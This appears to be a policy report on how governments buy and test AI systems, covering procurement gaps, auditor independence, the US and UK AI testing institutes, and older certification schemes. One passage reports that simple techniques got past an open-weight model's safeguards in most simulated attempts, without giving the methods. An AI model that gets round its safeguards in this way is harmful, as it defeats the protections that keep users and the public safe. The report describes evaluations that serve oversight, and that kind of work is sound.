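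The simplest way to avoid procurement review is to spend very little. Cities let staff use a government payment card for purchases below a certain price, and many AI tools are cheap or free. An IT director in one large city said his department knew little about such purchases and might learn of them only afterwards. One employee there had used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its maker. Companies, foundations and universities also donate AI systems. Olivia, the pseudonym of a city's procurement director, said the price limits exist to "triage risk", on the assumption that the most expensive projects are the riskiest. But even a free chatbot can cause harm if it gives residents wrong advice about their benefits.

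A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already negotiated. This saves time, but the city often has to accept the existing terms. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had the same problem when it wanted generative AI to help communities write disaster plans. Officials told GAO that they could not have met their deadlines with a new contract, so they used an existing one. Its terms did not let them require the vendor to test the system after the award.

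AI is hardest to control when it arrives in an update to software the agency already has. Six of the 19 city employees described trouble switching off AI features that vendors had added to office software. One city stopped paying for Zoom because its staff were uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. In Britain, *AI only works well if the foundations are strong* (Gallagher, 2026) lists "everyday software like Copilot" among the forms of AI that government now uses. GSA, which tests models for other agencies, also acquired a chatbot this way, when one it had never asked for came with software for tracking building maintenance. An agency that has not stated what a feature should do has no standard to test it against.

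Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside the formal process. Their interviews are good evidence that cities do acquire AI this way and that IT staff worry about it, but nobody counted the purchases, so "most" is a guess. The researchers found their cities through personal contacts, and their sample had too high a share of large cities. Small cities may well have weaker checks, since their employees more often said they felt unprepared.

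In formal purchases, cities had to sign a contract before they could use a system that the vendor kept behind a paywall, so until then they depended on demonstrations. Several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to once the system was in use and its faults appeared. Officials from the Pentagon's Maven programme, which uses AI to find possible targets in images, told GAO that they gave small contracts to several vendors and tested what each delivered before committing to larger purchases. A city could do the same with a paid trial, if its rules let it pay more than one firm for the same job.

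Some cities had closed the gaps in their review process. One sends everything involving a vendor, including gifts, through a central review. Another requires a review of every AI purchase and lets the reviewer reject it. When a vendor there said basic facts about its model's performance were "proprietary", the IT director turned the product down. Reviewers in other cities could not reject purchases, which went ahead even though the vendors had not met the city's standards.

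### Too few experts, and slow contracts

For its April 2026 review, GAO studied 13 AI purchases and 44 related contracts and agreements at four federal agencies, and interviewed officials there and at the Department of Commerce. All five reported the same six difficulties:

- getting access to experts
- protecting data and intellectual property
- slow, traditional contracting
- defining requirements and contract terms
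- testing early and continuously
- understanding prices

The agreement among the five is less striking because GAO picked out the difficulties that most of them had raised and then confirmed those difficulties with all five. GAO also chose the 13 purchases for their variety, so they cannot show how common each difficulty is across the government.

The shortage of experts makes testing harder. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) who were buying a system to help assess benefits claims struggled to write criteria for choosing between bids because they lacked technical knowledge. A city privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asks vendors for statistics such as R-squared, a measure of how closely predictions fit the data, but does not know what counts as a good result. In another city, the team buying a chatbot never discussed with the vendor the risk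 that it might make things up.

NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist, because the systems vary so much. This is a bigger problem for a central body that has to test every kind of system than for a benefits office that only needs to test how well a system sorts letters and already has letters to test it on.

The other complaint is how long procurement takes. VA leaders said that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, including up to a year for internal approval. A vendor would probably replace its model at least once in that time, so a test at the start would reveal little about the system delivered. But two years is also plenty of time to collect and label test letters, so the delay hardly justifies skipping the test, though it is a reason to run it late in the process.

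Agencies also fail to record what they learn. FEMA staff found that a model for assessing storm damage from aerial images had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor about the problem but did not record it, and FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months. Staff elsewhere in the agency could have relied on the model without knowing about the fault. FEMA has since retired the system.

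British public bodies also report difficulty finding staff with AI skills. According to *Use of AI in Government* (2025), by the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise public spending, 70% of the public bodies that answered a National Audit Office survey called recruiting and keeping such staff a barrier to adopting AI. About half of the digital and data jobs that the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. The committee also found no systematic way of sharing what departments learn from AI pilots. The survey covered AI use in general, so it is only indirect evidence about testing, but a department that cannot hire people to run an AI system is unlikely to have staff available to test it.

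Even fewer staff specialise in dealing with suppliers. *Government 'lacks capability' to address longstanding digital procurement issues* (Markson, 2025) reports that 15 of the 6,000 staff in the government's commercial network manage technology suppliers full time. The government spends about £14 billion a year with those suppliers. The National Audit Office's *Public services can benefit from government improving how it works* describes some of them as "bigger than government themselves", and their size limits what even an expert buyer can demand.

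Reform has been slow. The government promised a framework for buying AI by January 2026, then moved the date to September, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), which summarises an official letter to the committee. In June 2026 the committee complained that the government had marked several of the committee's recommendations on technology suppliers as closed without fully carrying them out, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026).

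### Where nobody pays for an assessment

Independent checks lag much further behind in poorer countries. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of AI systems over ten years in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia combined. Researchers have identified 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. GobLab, a university laboratory in Chile, has published summaries of more than a dozen assessments. Counting each of them separately would probably take the total past 20, but the gap between audits and algorithms would still be very large.

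A buyer who relies on a model's headline score can miss weaknesses, as one unpublished audit shows. In 2019 and 2020, Eticas, the auditing organisation behind the paper, examined a model that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for risk. Its headline score was 0.94, on a scale where 1 means the model ranks every child at risk above every child who is not, and 0.5 is no better than chance. But the model was meant to flag the 5% of children with the highest scores, and doing so caught only 73% of the children who later entered a protection programme that separated them from their families.

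About three children in 1,000 enter such a programme. Among 100,000 children, the model would flag 5,000, including 219 of the 300 who would later be separated, and miss the other 81. About 96% of the children it flagged would never be separated. The figure of 0.94 shows none of this. The developers had also left 16- and 17-year-olds out of the training data, yet the model scored them every month. The institutions that commissioned the audit received it in March 2020 and never released it.

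Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of funding rather than a lack of ability. Their organisation also carried out 13 lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with GIZ, the German development agency. Small teams with modest budgets found something to fix in every system. Most of the systems were still at an early stage, when changes are cheap. For a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee harvests, for example, the assessors recommended removing farmers' identities from the data before publishing it. But each of these assessments happened because a funder chose to pay for it, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no major funder of AI in these regions that makes independent evaluation a condition of funding. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, of which at most about $21 million, less than 0.5%, is set aside for oversight.

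The authors sell audits, so they would benefit from the rule they propose. Their own examples also suggest that money would not be enough. Amnesty International, which is well funded, tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but gave up because it could not get access. The authors describe weak institutions as the hardest constraint they meet, since a warning does little for a government with no staff to act on it. A funder's condition could secure money and access for an audit, but not the staff to respond to it.

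### Buying the tools for checking

An agency that decides to test may also need software, such as PySyft for double-blind evaluations or a service that detects changes in a model. There is much less evidence about what stops agencies from buying these tools. None of the studies above followed an agency that was trying to buy a verification tool, so most of the obstacles have to be inferred from how agencies buy other things.

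The first obstacle is probably money. A benefits office gets its budget for processing claims, which a testing tool doesn't do. Unless somebody has set money aside for testing, the tool competes for funding with the letter-sorting system it is supposed to check. The office could avoid this by including the cost of testing in the price of the system from the start, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommend to funders.

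A second difficulty is that several of these tools are free downloads from non-profits or research groups, so the office has no supplier obliged to fix a fault, answer a security questionnaire or accept liability. It could pay another firm to install and support the software, if it can find one that knows it. NIST, which wanted to study PySyft, signed a research agreement with OpenMined instead of buying anything. Such an agreement suits a scientific agency with its own engineers better than it suits a benefits office.

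Security approval is another obstacle. In the United States, an agency needs an "authority to operate" before it puts a system into use, which is a senior official's signed decision to accept the security risk of running it. Staff work out how much harm a breach would do, then choose matching protections and put them in place. An assessor checks that the protections work, and the official uses the results to decide. The agency must then keep monitoring the system. GAO notes that OMB's rules apply this requirement to AI, but does not report how long the approvals took or what they cost in the 13 purchases it studied. FedRAMP, a federal scheme for reusing security reviews of cloud services, can spare an agency some of the work.

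A testing tool that reads claimants' letters needs the same approval as the system it tests, so the office may face two approvals instead of one. The office also should not send real letters to a bidder whose system has not yet been approved. To test before it buys, it would have to remove the personal details from the letters, write fictional ones or use a test environment that already has approval. Removing the details takes staff time and may make the letters easier to sort than the originals.

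Fitting a tool to a government platform can also take work. The Census Bureau's xD team found this with its bias audit on cloud.gov, even before any security approval for confidential records.

These obstacles matter most for the advanced tools. An agency waiting for approval of a secure enclave can still run an acceptance test, which needs little more than a spreadsheet on computers the office already uses.

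### Which obstacles a rule could remove

The ranking below orders obstacles by the strength of the evidence for them, starting with the strongest. No study has measured which obstacle hinders testing the most, so the order does not reflect severity.

| Obstacle | Evidence | Would a rule remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people who can design or interpret a test | Officials at five US federal agencies, a British survey and interviews in US cities | No, it takes money and training |
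| Vendors do not disclose test results | 39 completed forms, plus interviews with vendors and officials | Largely, if bidders must allow a test |
| Purchases bypass review | Interviews in seven cities and a few federal cases, with no count of purchases | Largely, but reviewers need time |
| Contracts are slow or leave out testing | Officials' accounts of a few federal purchases | Partly |
| Nobody pays for independent assessment | One study, by auditors | Only if money comes with it |
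| Verification tools are hard to buy and approve | Mostly inference, plus one Census Bureau demonstration | Partly, through shared approvals and a testing budget |

The first two rows are supported by different kinds of evidence that agree. However, the two studies of American local government share several authors, so they are not fully independent.

A rule against undisclosed results should require vendors to let buyers test their tools, not complete more paperwork. Vendors have completed a 23-question form without giving a single performance figure. If the tender requires every finalist to sort the same set of letters, unseen beforehand, the office can measure performance without relying on what vendors report.

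To stop purchases from bypassing review, governments could send every AI tool to a reviewer, including free tools and new features in old software, but they would need enough reviewers to keep up. In Australia's pilot, none of the longer assessments got through legal review, and staff who face a wait like that have a strong incentive to open a free account without telling anyone. A city with one reviewer could instead base the review requirement on potential harm rather than price, so that it reviews a free tool that affects someone's benefits or housing but not an expensive one that schedules meeting rooms.

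## Who would do the checking: government staff or hired firms?

Sending more AI purchases to review only helps if there are reviewers. The benefits office may have nobody who can test a model on 149 appeals and interpret the result. It could borrow a specialist from elsewhere in government or hire a testing firm. A government tester doesn't depend on the vendor for income, but often works with little money and answers to politicians. A firm can bring skills the office lacks, but it wants repeat business, which gives it a reason to favor the vendor if the vendor hires it.

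### What public testers cost and how fast they work

The US testing centre, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 33 engineers and leave nothing for computing power. A centre of that size could not test every system that federal agencies buy, even if its remit extended beyond national security.

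The centre has also lost staff. OpenAI, whose models it tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may be acting out of public spirit, but it would also benefit, because a good result from a government laboratory is more convincing than one from a firm the developer has paid.

UK AISI found some of its experts by recruiting from American AI developers. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, by tomsmilton, describes these recruits as serving a "tour of duty" in government, after which they can help British start-ups. They know how companies build frontier models, which is hard to learn from outside. But a tester who plans to return to industry may be reluctant to embarrass a future employer, so hiring testers as government staff doesn't remove every conflict of interest. The essay's author runs Amodo, a Sheffield research company that would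 benefit if the government spent more on verification.

Ministries and contractors would both find it hard to hire people with some of the relevant skills. tomsmilton estimates that only about 15 engineers in the world work full time on tools for verifying international AI agreements. Some of these tools could also show a customer which model it is being served.

Other countries' institutes can test open-weight models too. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, published its own evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 30 October 2026. The evaluation found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

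Publication dates give a rough idea of how fast government testers work. The American centre published its assessments 22 days after the release of GLM-5.2 and 34 days after the release of GLM-5.3. The Japanese report on GLM-5.3 came out 77 days after the model's release. In Singapore's pilot, many of the hired firms' tests took two to four weeks. The tasks differed too much for a close comparison, but these figures don't suggest that firms are much faster once they start. Firms may well start later, because an agency has to choose one and sign a contract first.

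The tests of GLM-5.3 also show why a buyer might want a public tester. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same attacks never succeeded against the safeguarded Claude models they tested. They published this for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so a cautious buyer would want a second opinion. The American centre had provided one on part of the question twelve days earlier, when it judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

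### What the American centre stopped publishing

In June 2026, the Trump administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. The Wall Street Journal first reported this on 9 June, citing several people familiar with the matter (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November, ABC News was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

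That description is too broad. NIST lists five publications from the centre since the reported order:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese open-weight model |
| 23 July | Assessment of Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Chinese open-weight model |
| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Chinese open-weight model |
| Between 17 September and 24 November | Practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation | Methods |
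| 24 November | Draft guidance on uplift studies | Methods |

These publications are substantial. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is 21 pages long and covers the model's capabilities, safeguards and security. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how many tasks the models completed at each stage of ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

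All three models the centre has tested since June are Chinese, but it had concentrated on Chinese models before then too. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and another of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published between those two, covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The only pre-release test on NIST's list is a joint test with UK AISI from late 2024.

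The order therefore may have prevented the centre from starting a regular series of public reports on American models, though it doesn't seem to have ended an existing one. The centre's May agreements with American developers had just given it more unreleased models to write about. The reports on Chinese models were either outside the order or allowed as exceptions.

American models still appear in the centre's reports as points of comparison. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on cyber capabilities. Readers can learn something from these comparisons about American models already on sale, but little about any faults the centre may have found in them.

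UK AISI is more open about the newest closed models. It reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, were among the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. An American official without a security clearance can therefore learn more about some American models from the British government than from their own.

### The administration's reasons and its critics

The Journal's headline linked the June order to growing national-security concerns. A week earlier, Executive Order 14409 had called for classified tests of cyber capability. A detailed public report could undermine those tests by showing attackers which model to use and for what. That risk is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack but a weaker one to withhold every finding, since the British institute publishes broad conclusions about closed models.

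Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, made a similar distinction in a letter on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role and agreed that the government had to protect critical infrastructure, but he asked the White House to let the centre continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The reports published since his letter are more useful for warning businesses about such models than for helping other researchers.

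The administration gave coordination problems with the Commerce Department as a separate reason for changing who supervises the centre's staff. On 12 October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move from the centre to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official told The Information that the problems had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage the centre.

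In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. Some people think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics worry that the White House could politicise the centre's decisions, or that someone could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. They do not claim that anyone has changed a report.

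The centre is badly placed to resist such pressure. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has been acting director while also running the rest of the institute, which leaves less time to defend the centre's findings. The staff don't know who will lead them next.

Outsiders have also struggled to find out what rules the tests follow. Hale reported on 3 September that the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for information about the administration's testing framework (*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month. But the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

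These troubles show that a government tester needs protection from its own government as well as from vendors, though they wouldn't directly affect the benefits office's test of letter-sorting. A right to publish at least a summary of each test would give the tester some protection, if that right is put in writing before anyone sees the result. A fixed term for the director would add to it.

### Separating the standard from the verdict

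Moving the work to another agency doesn't solve the problem if that agency controls the whole process. The Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA both setting the threshold and judging models against it, because nobody outside the agency could catch a mistake.

If the threshold were too high or the test measured the wrong skill, the people who made the mistake would also be applying the test, and they would probably not notice. Outsiders might find such an error in ordinary research, but here they can't see the threshold or the test. Developers and the public would have to trust that the NSA is competent.

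The paper, by Mingyan Liu, proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from the country's federally funded research and development centres. These are laboratories that universities or non-profits run mainly for the government. Liu suggests four that have experience with both AI and cybersecurity, including one run by the non-profit MITRE. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services under FedRAMP.

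The laboratories would be less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them. A laboratory that repeatedly found fault with the NSA might worry about its next contract. It would be freer to criticise if it could also send its classified findings to a congressional committee.

Adding an assessor also takes time. Liu considers the added burden manageable because the laboratories already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. But the government has at most 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with trusted partners, so a separate two-week assessment would use nearly half that time. The assessors could avoid most of the delay by examining the threshold and test methods in advance, then rechecking only a few of the models.

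The benefits office has a milder version of the same problem. It sets the pass mark, runs the test and decides whether the system has passed, though the vendor knows the pass mark and can dispute individual letters. The manager who chose the system may want it to pass, so someone from another team should run the test even if the office doesn't hire an outsider.

### Britain's attempt to build a market

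The British government wants private firms to do much more of this work. In its September 2025 roadmap, it counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market. It put their gross value added in 2024 at about £1.01 billion, meaning the value of what they produced minus the goods and services they used up in producing it. It also estimates that the sector employs 12,500 people, or about 24 per company.

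The benefits office would have fewer than 524 independent testers to choose from. The same roadmap estimates that 161 assurance firms are based in the UK, so most of the 524 are presumably foreign companies that operate in Britain. The total also includes businesses that do more than test other people's systems, and according to the roadmap, third-party providers are a relatively small part of the market.

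The government thinks the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to adopting AI. That would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. The figure is what the government hopes for, not evidence that public bodies will buy that much testing.

The roadmap identifies four obstacles:

- **Quality.** Buyers can't easily tell good assurance from bad. Certificates for people who do this work exist, but none comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.
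- **Skills.** An assessor may need to understand machine learning, law, technical standards and the effects on society. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use.
- **Access to information.** Firms often hold back what an assessor needs. The roadmap suggests secure enclaves as one solution.
- **Innovation.** Assessors have few places to work with developers on new methods, and investors have little incentive to fund them.

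The first obstacle can make the others worse. If the benefits office can't tell a thorough tester from a careless one, it will be tempted to choose the cheaper bid, and thorough firms will find it harder to pay for skilled staff.

The government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods firms use, or accrediting firms, and chose to start with professionals. It planned a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics and lists of the skills and information assessors need. Certification or registration would come later.

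The roadmap says that certifying methods could be slow and expensive. It cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval took an average of six months to a year and many firms stayed out because of the cost. Certified methods could also become outdated because AI testing is still changing. The roadmap says accrediting firms is difficult too, because they sell so many different services.

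Singapore went ahead with accreditation in May 2026, but only for firms that test AI. This narrower scope makes it easier to define what makes a firm competent. Under Britain's approach, a certified professional may still work for a firm that gives her two days to do a test that needs two weeks.

### Where the £11 million went

The roadmap also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. In January 2026, the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement with £10.5 million of public money. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, leads it. The centre will work on standards for AI models and help companies develop and pilot assurance tools.

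ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund. If all of the centre's money comes from the fund, only £500,000 remains for everything else, about what an earlier government competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, awarded to four teams working on bias audits. But the government may have counted the two sums differently, so the remainder could be larger.

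OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), last updated on 28 July, still says that the fund "will issue" £11 million and names no winners. The centre is therefore the fund's clearest result so far. It could give private testers reliable measurements to work from, as the laboratory does for other industries with length and time. But the programme was meant to strengthen the private market, and most of its money seems to have gone to a public laboratory.

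### Lessons from defence, intelligence and police

British security bodies have tried using both government staff and hired firms. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 interviews with officials and industry providers, held between August and October 2025. Karner, Knack and colleagues work mainly at CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute.

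The intelligence agencies do most of their AI assurance themselves. They adopted AI early, when few firms offered to check it, and already had skilled staff. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, built a tool called Bailo that keeps records of AI models and puts each record through a technical review and a policy review. GCHQ has since published the code.

The armed forces use both their own staff and outside firms. They have a unit for trials in realistic conditions, but several interviewees called outside firms "critical" because the forces lack the people and resources to do everything. The defence company QinetiQ already tests military equipment at 16 Ministry of Defence sites, which shows that a contractor can work inside secure facilities under a long agreement.

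Police forces rely more on outsiders for routine tests. For live facial recognition, they asked the National Physical Laboratory for an independent test of accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company. Buyers who commission such tests should ask which organisation ran them, because it may not be the one named on the report.

The interviews and the examples above suggest the following comparison:

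| | Government staff | Hired firm |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Learn the agency's systems and keep that knowledge | Specialists are available sooner, but the agency may learn little |
| Cost | High at first, then lower for repeated tests | No laboratory to build, but a fee for every test |
| Access to secrets | Easier, especially with security clearances | Depends on vetting, which few firms have passed |
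| Independence | No income from the vendor, but exposed to political pressure | Depends on who chooses and pays the firm |
| Speed | Can start at once, unless too many agencies are waiting | Fast under an existing contract, slow if the firm needs vetting |

The interviewees disagreed most about cost. Some thought outsourcing was cheaper than building and running test facilities, particularly in the short term. Others preferred in-house assurance because they could use existing processes, which one called "free resources", although staff time still costs money. The study gives no prices, so it doesn't show which option is cheaper. An office that buys one AI system every few years will probably save money by hiring a firm, while a department that tests a new system every month has more reason to employ its own staff.

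Secrecy can leave so few eligible firms that there is no competition. Police interviewees said they kept going back to the same few companies because those had already passed vetting. They worried about becoming dependent on particular vendors, including the firms that do the checking. One interviewee said that a process in which all development happened "outside of Crown control" would be neither desirable nor trustworthy.

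Hired firms also complain that they often can't see the data or learn the intended use of the system they are supposed to assess. They object that official guidance is for AI to be "responsible", with no pass mark defined, and that short contracts make it risky to build a specialised service that the customer may drop after a pilot. A small firm may be unable to take that risk, which leaves the work to larger ones.

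Karner and colleagues want multi-year contracts, a central office to help agencies work out which tests they need, and more training for officials who buy assurance. They also suggest trying outside testers on low-risk systems first. Their briefing aims to help the market grow, and some of their interviewees sell assurance, so its case for outsourcing deserves some caution, though it also records where officials would rather keep the work in-house.

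Two of the approaches they describe combine the routes. In one, several agencies could share a public laboratory that does most of the testing, and each agency would add checks for its own needs. This would suit a benefits office that can't keep a specialist busy all year, but an understaffed laboratory would delay testing. In the other, the government could set the criteria and the pass mark, have firms test against them, and then validate the result itself or through another tester.

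### When the vendor pays the tester

Several officials told Karner and colleagues that vendors who vouch for their own products are marking their own homework. In September 2026, President Trump nevertheless called for "tremendous self-policing" by AI developers under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies.

Paying an outside firm to test a product is better than letting the vendor test it, but it creates a conflict of interest, because a firm that fails too many of its customers' products may lose those customers. The firm can please them without falsifying anything by agreeing to test a product only on typed letters, accepting the vendor's definition of an error, or describing a serious fault in mild language.

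Even scrupulously honest testers can produce a misleading result if the vendor decides which reports to show. A letter-sorting system that misses 2% of appeals has a 4.9% chance of passing the test on 149. If the vendor hires ten honest firms and each uses different letters, the chance that at least one of them passes the system is:

1 − (1 − 0.049)¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A vendor that has ten tests done can give the office the successful report and withhold the others. If each test takes 50–100 hours of work, as many did in Singapore, all ten would take 500–1,000 hours. That is too expensive for a small sale but could be worthwhile for a national contract.

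A code of ethics, such as the one planned in Britain, would discourage firms from softening their findings, but it wouldn't stop this kind of selection, because every firm in the example behaves properly. To prevent it, the vendor would have to disclose every test it had commissioned, ideally by registering each one before it began. More simply, the office could ignore the vendor's reports and commission its own test.

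If the office can't afford the test, it could have the vendors pay without letting them choose the tester. Every bidder could pay the same fee into a fund, which the office would use to hire one firm to test all the finalists. The firm would get paid regardless of the results and would send them directly to the office. Small bidders might need a discount, and vendors would probably recover the cost through higher prices.

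Testers can depend on developers for access as well as money. UK AISI doesn't need developers' fees, but it does need their permission to test closed models before release. Developers might refuse the next request from an institute that published harsh reports. Governments could reduce this pressure by legally requiring developers to give access, or by making access a condition of selling to the public sector.

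A contractor can also lose its independence when another company buys it. The consultancy Accenture bought Faculty, a British AI company whose work included projects with UK AISI, for about $1 billion in January 2026, according to tomsmilton. A firm with no ties to a vendor when the office hired it could gain them through its new owner. The contract should therefore require the tester to report changes of ownership and allow the office to replace the tester if one occurs.

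The office can guard against careless or dishonest marking by re-marking a small random sample of the results. If a tester has got 10% of its results wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen results are all correct is about 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 29. Office staff could therefore re-mark 29 letters and have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. This would take about an hour at two minutes a letter. Re-marking would not reveal that the tester had used unusually easy letters, so the office should choose the test letters itself.

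## How have older government testing and certification schemes fared?

American agencies have already had to decide who should check other technologies. NIST's own staff test face recognition software. Private laboratories test encryption products, and NIST issues the certificates. Cloud services go through FedRAMP, where the vendor hires the assessor and a small government office reviews the result.

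### Face recognition

A developer that wants NIST to test its face recognition software signs an agreement, adapts the software to a standard interface, encrypts it and sends NIST a download link. *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, which covers one of NIST's tests, says that taking part is free and open to developers worldwide. The software arrives as machine code, so NIST can run it but can't easily see how it works. NIST tests it on images the developer never sees, then publishes the software's error rates and ranking.

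NIST used to test facial recognition software every two to four years. Companies wanted more frequent tests, and since 2017 they have been able to submit software at any time, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). NIST now accepts a new version every four months in most tracks.

Taxpayers fund NIST's tests, and developers, who take part voluntarily, get publicity. Neurotechnology, a biometrics firm, advertises its rank on its website and reports that NIST's table lists 451 developers.

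Face recognition software can make two kinds of mistake. In a false match, it decides that photographs of two different people show the same person. In a false non-match, it fails to recognise that two photographs show the same person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images for *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. Most algorithms' error rates differed between demographic groups. When the algorithms compared one photograph with another, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

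Suppose the benefits office used such software to check claimants' identities online, and it wrongly accepted one in 10,000 people impersonating claimants from one group. If the rate for another group were 100 times as high, it would accept one in 100, and claimants in that group would be far easier to impersonate.

The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, replied that only four of 116 algorithms tested on police mugshots had a false-match rate above 1% for any demographic group. This is a fair point for a single comparison, but police often compare a face with a whole database. At a false-match rate of 0.5%, comparing one face with 10,000 photographs would produce about 50 wrong matches.

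The trade group also pointed out in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that the best algorithms performed far better than the worst, and that many submissions were at an early stage of development. Buyers could therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing a better algorithm, but there is little public evidence that agencies used the rankings to do so. US Customs and Border Protection responded to the 2019 findings by defending its use of the technology and describing its precautions, according to HSToday's *CBP Defends Facial Recognition Use After NIST Report Finds Bias in Technology*. That public response doesn't show that the findings influenced which product the agency bought. Buyers also need to check that a vendor is selling the version NIST tested, because NIST describes the submissions as prototypes.

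Face recognition improved quickly while NIST was testing it. NIST reported in 2018 that the most accurate software failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, down from about 4% in 2014. Most of the improvement came from neural networks, which developers adopted in those years. The tests gave developers a common target and showed everyone else how much the software had improved, but nobody can say how much slower progress would have been without them.

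### Why developers could hand over their software

NIST's arrangement avoids half of the confidentiality problem. NIST keeps its images secret on its own machines, and the developer trusts NIST with a copy of its confidential software, so neither needs a secure enclave.

A government laboratory can afford to run hundreds of face recognition programs because the software is small. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) gives interface rules that since 2020 have allowed 1.5 seconds for extracting the features of a face from an image. The largest language models each need a cluster of expensive chips, and to test several at the same time, NIST would have to buy or rent a cluster for each.

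The developer of a large model also has more to lose from theft, because a thief could use a stolen copy for almost anything, while a face recognition program can do only one job. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme uses the same one-sided arrangement, so it should suit small, specialised models better than the most capable ones. If the benefits office's vendor had built its letter-sorter on a small model, it could reasonably hand over a copy.

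Developers can still learn about the secret images indirectly. A firm that submits three versions a year sees which changes raise its score, and could gradually tune its software to NIST's collection. NIST limits this by restricting submissions, and can limit it further by adding new images.

### Encryption modules

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data, manages keys or checks digital signatures. It may be software or a physical device. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect their information must use modules validated under the FIPS 140 standard.

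FedRAMP's *Strengthening the use of cryptography to secure federal cloud systems* (2024) describes how private laboratories and NIST divide the work of validating cryptographic modules. The vendor hires a government-accredited private laboratory, which tests the module against the standard and sends its report to NIST. NIST then checks that the module has met every requirement. It also requires a signed letter from the laboratory recommending validation, and the review can't begin until NIST has received its fee. NIST may then send questions back to the laboratory or the vendor.

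The whole process can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months, according to ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*. Vendors put up with this because they would otherwise lose federal customers.

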